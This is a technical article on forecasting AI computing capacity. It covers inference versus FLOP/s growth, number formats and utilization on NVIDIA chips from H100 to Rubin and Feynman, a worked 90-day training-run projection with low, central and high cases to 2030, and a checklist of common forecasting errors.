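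Operators can move cached results to slower storage, and SemiAnalysis says they have to for long conversations. Nexithon Technologies reports a test of this by WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider. With shared storage added, an eight-GPU B300 server produced 3.7 times as many answer tokens per GPU-hour. Without it, 60% of the prefill work went to recomputing context the system had already processed. A FLOP total would include that repeated work, even though it added nothing to the output.

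Epoch AI combined the index with its chip sales data. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6×, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. According to the Russian report, the comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 and covers all AI chips sold up to each date, with a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1× for inference growth. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips account for the gap. By mid-2026 they provided 50% of the world's 8-bit compute but about 73% of its agentic inference capacity, or 2.7 times as much inference capacity per unit of 8-bit compute as all other chips combined.

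The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, a GB300's actual throughput was about half the estimate. This error would not affect the growth rate if it were the same for every chip, but newer chips tend to have less mature software. The result also applies only to very long contexts. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that how much arithmetic agents need relative to memory varies substantially between uses. In May, Epoch AI had projected growth of 3.4× a year for Kimi K2.6, with little difference between short and long prompts.

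### Will inference keep outgrowing FLOP/s?

The gap between 4.6× and 2.6× is unlikely to last, because it comes from replacing Hopper chips with Blackwell. The table shows how much each new chip improves on the one before. The third row uses the FP8 rate for Hopper chips and the dense FP4 rate for the others.

| Measure | H100 to H200 | H200 to GB300 | GB300 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 rate | 1.0× | 2.5× | 1.6× |
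| FP8 rate | 1.0× | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| Dense rate in narrowest format | 1.0× | 7.6× | 2.3× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.4× |
| Memory size | 1.8× | 2.0× | 1.0× |
| Inference Performance Index | about 3× | 8× | 2.2× |

The "about 3×" is the least certain entry. It combines two figures for the GB300's inference capacity: roughly 25 times the H100's, according to Nexithon Technologies, and 8 times the H200's, according to the Russian report.

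From GB300 to Rubin, the 8-bit rate rises more than the index, so a forecaster who adjusts upwards because FLOP/s understated inference growth in the past year would be correcting in the wrong direction for Rubin. Growth in the index already seems to be slowing. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6× growth of the whole stock.

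The dense rate in the narrowest format comes close to the index for the last two steps, probably partly by coincidence, but not for the first, where only memory changed. It also underestimates the gain reported in SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a GB300 produced up to 2.8 times as many tokens per second as a GB200 at the same speed per user. The GB300's FP4 rate and memory size are both 1.5 times the GB200's, and its bandwidth is the same. SemiAnalysis attributes the gain to the extra memory, which made it possible to divide the work more efficiently.

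Vendors' ratios can be much larger than the index suggests. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports NVIDIA's claim that Rubin has over ten times the GB300's throughput per watt on Kimi K3. The result is preliminary, and MLCommons has not confirmed it. NVIDIA compared the two systems at equal response speed, and the choice of speed has a large effect. Nexithon Technologies describes a Vera Rubin system that produced 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 161 tokens per second per user but only 804 in total. If NVIDIA picks a speed that the GB300 can barely sustain, the ratio can be almost any size.

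### Where to count FP4

A forecast of total AI capacity should include FP4 in some form. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading developers, so large pretraining runs can't be its main use. Epoch AI also finds that token use is growing roughly 10× a year, which suggests that inference will take a growing share. Counting only BF16 or FP8 would rate the GB300 no higher than the GB200, though the GB300 is clearly better at inference.

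The objection to counting in FP4 is that the total depends on how many operators use the format. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that unrestricted exports of H200s to China would shrink the United States' advantage in AI computing to between 6.7× and 1.2×, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt FP4. The H200 has no FP4 mode, so the advantage of owning Blackwells grows as more developers adopt it. For the chips it covers, the index avoids some of this problem because it models a specific workload. For other chips, the dense FP4 rate is a rough substitute, provided the forecaster also checks the memory.

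Forecasts of pretraining runs should leave out both the index and the full FP4 rate. Pretraining processes many thousands of tokens together and keeps no KV cache of earlier conversations, so it gains little from the memory that raised the index. Switching from FP8 to NVFP4 sped up NVIDIA's training benchmarks by only 3% to 41%. Over two years, growth of 4.6× a year compounds to 21×, while 2.6× a year compounds to 6.8×, so using inference capacity as a proxy for pretraining compute would give an estimate about three times too high.

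## A projection worked through with each figure

NVIDIA's example site, with 100 megawatts of power and 40,000 Rubin GPUs, makes a convenient test case. Suppose a developer uses all of it for one pretraining run of 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. The quick way to project the run's compute is to multiply the site's headline rate, 2 zettaFLOP/s, by a utilization of 40%:

$$2 \times 10^{21} \times 0.4 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6} \approx 6.2 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

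For this to be right, every GPU would have to do 20 petaFLOP/s of useful work. Rubin's dense FP8 peak is 17.5 petaFLOP/s, so no FP8 run could reach that rate. An NVFP4 run would need 57% of the dense NVFP4 peak, about twice the best NVFP4 utilization in NVIDIA's Blackwell benchmarks.

The table repeats the calculation using dense rates and the utilization measured in each format when NVIDIA trained Llama 3 8B on Blackwell, assuming the chip was the GB200.

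| Figure used | Site rate, exaFLOP/s | Utilization | Compute in 90 days, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline (sparse NVFP4) | 2,000 | 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Dense BF16 | 160 | 46.6% | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Dense FP8 | 700 | 30.9% | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Dense NVFP4 | 1,400 | 18.5% | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |

The headline estimate is 3.7 times the FP8 one and almost 11 times the BF16 one. The dense estimates still rest on several assumptions, most of them generous:

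- All 40,000 GPUs work on the same run for all 90 days, with no failures or restarts.
- A large run is as efficient as a short benchmark of an 8-billion-parameter dense model, which production runs seldom are.
- Every GPU can run at its rated speed. The site has 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including CPUs, networking and cooling. At the maximum of 2.3 kilowatts that Chu and colleagues give for Rubin, the GPUs alone would draw 92 megawatts, so NVIDIA probably has a lower power setting in mind.
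- Rubin reaches the same share of its peak as the GB200 did in the same format.

The last assumption is the weakest because it requires every part of a training step to speed up 3.5 times, as the tensor cores did in FP8 and NVFP4.

### Splitting the training step

A better estimate scales the parts of the step separately. In a 100-millisecond BF16 step on the GB200, 49.4 milliseconds shrink with the number format, to 24.7 in FP8 and 12.4 in NVFP4. The other 50.6 milliseconds stay the same.

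Now move the same step to Rubin. Let the part that depends on the format shrink in line with the peak rate, and let the rest shrink in line with memory bandwidth, which rises from 8 to 19.2 terabytes per second, or 2.4 times. In FP8 this gives

$$\frac{24.7}{3.5} + \frac{50.6}{2.4} = 7.1 + 21.1 = 28.1 \text{ milliseconds}$$

The GB200 took 75.3 milliseconds, so Rubin is 2.7 times as fast. Multiplying the GB200's 1,547 teraFLOP/s by the unrounded ratio gives 4.1 petaFLOP/s per GPU.

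| Format | GB200 step, ms | Rubin step, ms | Gain | PetaFLOP/s per GPU | Share of dense peak | 90 days, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 100 | 52.0 | 1.9× | 2.2 | 56% | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |
| FP8 | 75.3 | 28.1 | 2.7× | 4.1 | 24% | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| NVFP4 | 63.0 | 24.6 | 2.6× | 4.7 | 14% | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

The FP8 and NVFP4 estimates are about a quarter lower than before. Three-quarters of Rubin's FP8 step time now goes to work that the tensor cores' narrow formats don't speed up, so switching to NVFP4 gains only 14%.

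The BF16 row shows a flaw in the method. Training rarely reaches 56% of peak, and Rubin does so here only because the calculation assumes that all the other work runs 2.4 times as fast. But some of that work is multiplication that stays in BF16, and Rubin does this only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200. The earlier rough split of the NVFP4 benchmark put such multiplications at about 20 of the 50.6 milliseconds. Dividing those 20 milliseconds by 1.6 and the other 30.6 by 2.4 lowers the results to $6.5 \times 10^{26}$ in BF16, $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ in FP8 and $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ in NVFP4.

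A 2021 NVIDIA analysis gives some outside support for scaling about 30% of the step with memory. It attributed 28–30% of deep-learning run time to limited memory bandwidth (cited in Ohara, 2026, *「銅配線はまだ重要か？ 答えはYesだ」 NVIDIA CEOジェンスンが語った2028年ロードマップとNVLink 8の衝撃*). The analysis predates all the chips compared here, so the close match is partly luck.

The remainder also includes time spent waiting for other GPUs, which depends more on the links between chips than on memory. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, NVIDIA lowered its figures for a rack's memory bandwidth from 1,580 to 1,400 terabytes per second and for each GPU's NVLink connection from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second, reportedly because the signals were unreliable at the higher speed. NVLink is therefore 1.67 times as fast as the GB200's, down from twice as fast. The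 next table shows how the FP8 estimate changes with the speed-up assumed for the whole remainder.

| What the remainder keeps pace with | Speed-up | FP8 compute in 90 days, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The tensor cores (constant utilization) | 3.5× | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Memory at the original 22 TB/s | 2.75× | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Memory at the current 19.2 TB/s | 2.4× | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| NVLink at 3 TB/s | 1.67× | 9.7 × 10²⁶ |
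| Nothing | 1× | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |

CoreWeave's early MLPerf results give a rough check on the FP8 estimate. Rubin ran DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast as the GB200, which matches the estimate, but it ran Llama 3.1 8B, which is much closer to the model behind the estimate, only 1.9 times as fast. At 1.9 times the GB200's FP8 throughput, the site would produce $9.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ probably requires mature software, and about $10^{27}$ is more likely in Rubin's first year.

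### NVIDIA's claim of one-fourth the GPUs

NVIDIA is more optimistic. It projects that training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month would take one-fourth as many GPUs with Rubin as with the GB200, which means four times the throughput per GPU. NVIDIA does not state the number format or how many parameters are active for each token.

A fourfold speedup is more than the gain in dense peak rate in any format. If both chips train in FP8, Rubin's utilization would have to be 14% higher than the GB200's, but the step-time estimate puts it almost a quarter lower. In the Llama 3 8B example, everything outside the format-dependent part would have to run 4.3 times as fast. That model can't reach a fourfold speedup with BF16 on both chips, because four times the GB200's 1,165 teraFLOP/s is more than Rubin's BF16 peak.

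NVIDIA may have compared FP8 on the GB200 with NVFP4 on Rubin. The step-time estimates for that pairing give a gain of 3.1 times, which is closer but still short. The remaining gap could come from the kind of model. A 10-trillion-parameter model has to be split across many GPUs, and Rubin's larger memory allows a simpler split, with less communication and recomputation. Using fewer GPUs also reduces the time they spend waiting for each other. An 8-billion-parameter benchmark doesn't measure these effects.

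The claim is therefore possible, but NVIDIA marks it as a projection subject to change, and the measured gain on DeepSeek-V3 is 2.7 times. Applying the factor of four to the GB200's FP8 throughput would give the site $1.9 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 90 days. That is a reasonable upper limit for an FP8 forecast and still less than a third of the headline estimate.

### Runs that mix formats

Developers may train in NVFP4 for most of a run and switch to a wider format near the end. To combine the two stages, work out how long each takes and add the times. Take a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP on the same site, with 70% of the operations in the NVFP4 stage and 30% in the FP8 stage, and use the step-time estimates of 4.73 and 4.14 petaFLOP/s per GPU:

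$$\frac{7 \times 10^{26}}{40{,}000 \times 4.73 \times 10^{15}} = 42.8 \text{ days}, \qquad \frac{3 \times 10^{26}}{40{,}000 \times 4.14 \times 10^{15}} = 21.0 \text{ days}$$

The run takes 63.8 days. Dividing its operations by its time gives a blended rate of 4.54 petaFLOP/s per GPU, which is the weighted harmonic mean of the two rates:

$$\frac{1}{0.7/4.73 + 0.3/4.14} = 4.54$$

Using an ordinary average by mistake would do no harm here, since it gives 4.55, but it matters when the rates are further apart. At peak rates of 35 and 17.5 petaFLOP/s, the ordinary average is 29.8, which is 11% above the correct harmonic mean of 26.9. If the final 18% of the operations run in BF16 at 1.86 petaFLOP/s, they take 36% of the time, and the blended rate drops to 3.7 petaFLOP/s.

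The ordinary average is correct when the shares are shares of time. The format mix by year given earlier is measured in chip time, so the ordinary average applies. The harmonic formula would give a rate that is too low for those shares.

The correction for exempt layers should be applied only to peak rates. NVIDIA measured its 1,850 teraFLOP/s for NVFP4 with the last four layers in BF16, so correcting that throughput would count the slow layers twice.

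### Rubin Ultra

The next chips on NVIDIA's roadmap have far fewer published figures, and Rubin Ultra has the most among them. NVIDIA announced it in March 2025 as a package with four large dies, twice as many as Rubin, for release in the second half of 2027. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* reports 100 petaFLOP/s of FP4 per package and, per rack, 15 exaFLOP/s for "FP4 inference" and 5 for "FP8 training". NVIDIA was counting dies at the time, so the 576 in the rack's name refers to dies, which make up 144 packages. heise's *Kyber Rack* gives the same ratings for the version NVIDIA displayed in 2026, described there as having 144 accelerators.

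Dividing by 144 gives 104 petaFLOP/s in FP4, close to the rating of 100, and 34.7 in FP8. Dividing by 576 gives 26 and 8.7, which would make Rubin Ultra look half as fast as Rubin. The rack's memory bandwidth of 4.6 petabytes per second is 32 terabytes per second per package. Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on data-centre hardware, lists the rack's bandwidth as 4,600 petabytes per second, which would be a thousand times too high and is presumably a unit error.

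These accounts give no BF16 rate and do not specify whether the FP4 rate is sparse. It almost certainly is, because 100 petaFLOP/s is exactly twice Rubin's sparse 50, for twice the dies. NVIDIA's claim of 14 times the GB300 rack is also consistent with this, since it comes from dividing 15 exaFLOP/s by the GB300 rack's *dense* total of 1.08, the same mismatch as in the claims for Rubin.

If a vendor publishes only a sparse FP4 headline, the ratios of earlier chips give a range for the rates a training forecast needs. The GB200, GB300 and Rubin have these ratios:

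| To get | Divide the sparse FP4 rate by | Four-die Rubin Ultra, petaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Dense FP4 | 1.33 to 2 | 50–75 |
| FP8 | 2.9 to 4 | 25–35 |
| BF16 | 8 to 12.5 | 8–12.5 |

The FP8 rate calculated from the rack total is 34.7 petaFLOP/s, at the top of its range, as expected from Rubin's own ratio. The same ratio gives best guesses for the missing figures of 70 petaFLOP/s in dense FP4 and 8 petaFLOP/s in BF16.

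But NVIDIA may never sell the four-die chip. In June, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had dropped it over manufacturing concerns. *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相！ 180層CoWoS-Lの歪曲トラブルと、急造ラックNVL576に透ける苦肉の策* (Ohara, 2026) adds, citing unnamed sources, that the layer connecting the dies warped and came loose, that two rounds of prototypes failed to work, and that Rubin Ultra was missing from the roadmap slide NVIDIA showed in June.

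NVIDIA has not confirmed any of this. It told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact." *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, which includes that statement, also covers reports of versions with 192 or 256 gigabytes of memory instead of the announced 1 terabyte. In November 2026 NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, again said the roadmap was on track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), but neither statement confirms the number of dies.

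In a projection with a fixed number of GPUs, assuming four dies per GPU instead of two doubles the projected compute. A two-die Rubin Ultra would probably have about the same rates as Rubin. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* describes another possibility, in which NVIDIA puts two two-die packages side by side on a board to match the performance of the chip it originally announced. NVIDIA's marketing would then determine whether the board counts as one GPU or two. A forecast for these years should state how many dies it assumes per GPU.

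The date is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* covers a reported delay to the 144-package rack, so a four-die chip in 2027 is best treated as an unlikely high case.

### Feynman and other chips without ratings

NVIDIA has given no FLOP rate in any format for Feynman, the architecture planned for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reports that Feynman will use stacked dies and custom memory. Ohara notes in his April article that these two features were all NVIDIA had made public. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor* reports that Feynman will use TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, but that does not determine how the designers will divide the chip between formats.

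Feynman has no headline figure to divide, so the only guide is how much earlier generations improved. Repeating the last two BF16 gains, which were between 1.6 and 2.5 times, would give Feynman 6.4 to 10 petaFLOP/s in BF16. Repeating the FP8 gains of 2.5 and 3.5 times would give it 44 to 61 petaFLOP/s in FP8. The FP8 range should extend lower, because NVIDIA may stop favouring that format, and a gain of only 1.6 times would give 28 petaFLOP/s. Stacked dies could push the figures above these ranges, since none of the earlier chips used them.

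It's risky to rely on a roadmap for more than the next chip. NVIDIA's March 2026 roadmap no longer included the Rubin CPX, the inference chip it had announced the year before. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that in November NVIDIA introduced a separate Rubin chip for scientific simulation, expected in 2028. "Rubin" in a forecast for that year could mean the original Rubin or the simulation chip, which may well have a different balance of number formats.

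### Low, central and high cases to 2030

The table extends the 90-day run to 2030. It assumes the developer always has 40,000 GPUs and replaces them with current ones, so the cases differ only in the rate and the utilization and growth that go with it. All entries are in FLOP.

| Case | Growth per year | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: BF16 | 1.42× | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
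| Central: FP8, step-time estimate | 1.55× | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 7.4 × 10²⁷ |
| High: dense NVFP4 | 1.72× | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |
| Headline | 2.67× | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁹ |

The low case uses the growth in BF16 rates since the H100. The high case uses the growth in FP8 rates, because NVFP4 has no comparable history and another halving of bit width is unlikely. The high case also assumes utilization stays at 18.5%, which would require memory and networking to improve as fast as the tensor cores.

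The central case grows at the same rate as memory bandwidth, which rose by a factor of 5.7 from the H100 to Rubin, or 1.55 per year. Bandwidth is a better guide than the peak rate because Rubin already spends most of its FP8 step waiting on something other than FP8 arithmetic. If FP8 peak rates also grew by a factor of 1.55 per year, a 2028 GPU would have 42 petaFLOP/s, near the middle of the range for Feynman.

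The high case is 3.5 times the low one in 2026 and 7.6 times in 2030. The headline case is 4.8 times the central one in 2026 and 43 times in 2030. Most of that gap comes from the headline case's growth rate, which includes the one-off move from dense BF16 to sparse FP4. The headline trend implies a GPU rated at 133 petaFLOP/s in 2027, but NVIDIA has announced only 100 for the four-die Rubin Ultra, and a two-die version would probably have about 50.

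Chips improve in steps, so individual years will deviate from even a good trend. With a two-die Rubin Ultra, the central case would be nearly flat in 2027 and would have to catch up when Feynman arrives. If power per GPU keeps rising, the site would need more than 100 megawatts by 2030, so a projection that assumes a fixed power supply should use lower growth rates than these.

### Checking a finished forecast

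Most of these errors are visible in the results. Dividing the projected compute by the number of GPUs and by the run's length in seconds gives the useful rate per GPU, which can be compared with the chip's dense peak in the format the run is supposed to use.

| Error | How it shows in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Using a utilization from one format with the peak of another | The useful rate is implausibly close to the dense peak of the training format, or above it. The headline estimate needs 114% of Rubin's FP8 peak. |
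| Treating a sparse rate as dense | The assumed peak is 1.33 to 2 times the vendor's dense figure. |
| Changing format partway through a trend | Growth per chip jumps in the year of the change. Anything above about 1.7× a year since the H100 needs an explanation. |
| Comparing a new chip's sparse rate with an old chip's dense rate | The speed-up is larger than the dense peak ratio in every format, as with the 5× claim for Rubin. |
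| Counting dies as packages, or the reverse | The rate per GPU is off by exactly 2 or 4, and a new chip may look slower than the one before. |
| Dividing a total by racks that hold no GPUs | The rate per rack is too low. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) describes a 40-rack system, which comes to 1.5 exaFLOP/s per rack instead of Rubin's 3.6. |
| Averaging rates by share of operations | The stages of the run add up to more days than the forecast allows. |
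| Counting a chip that is only on a roadmap | Compute doubles in one year although the number of GPUs stays the same. |
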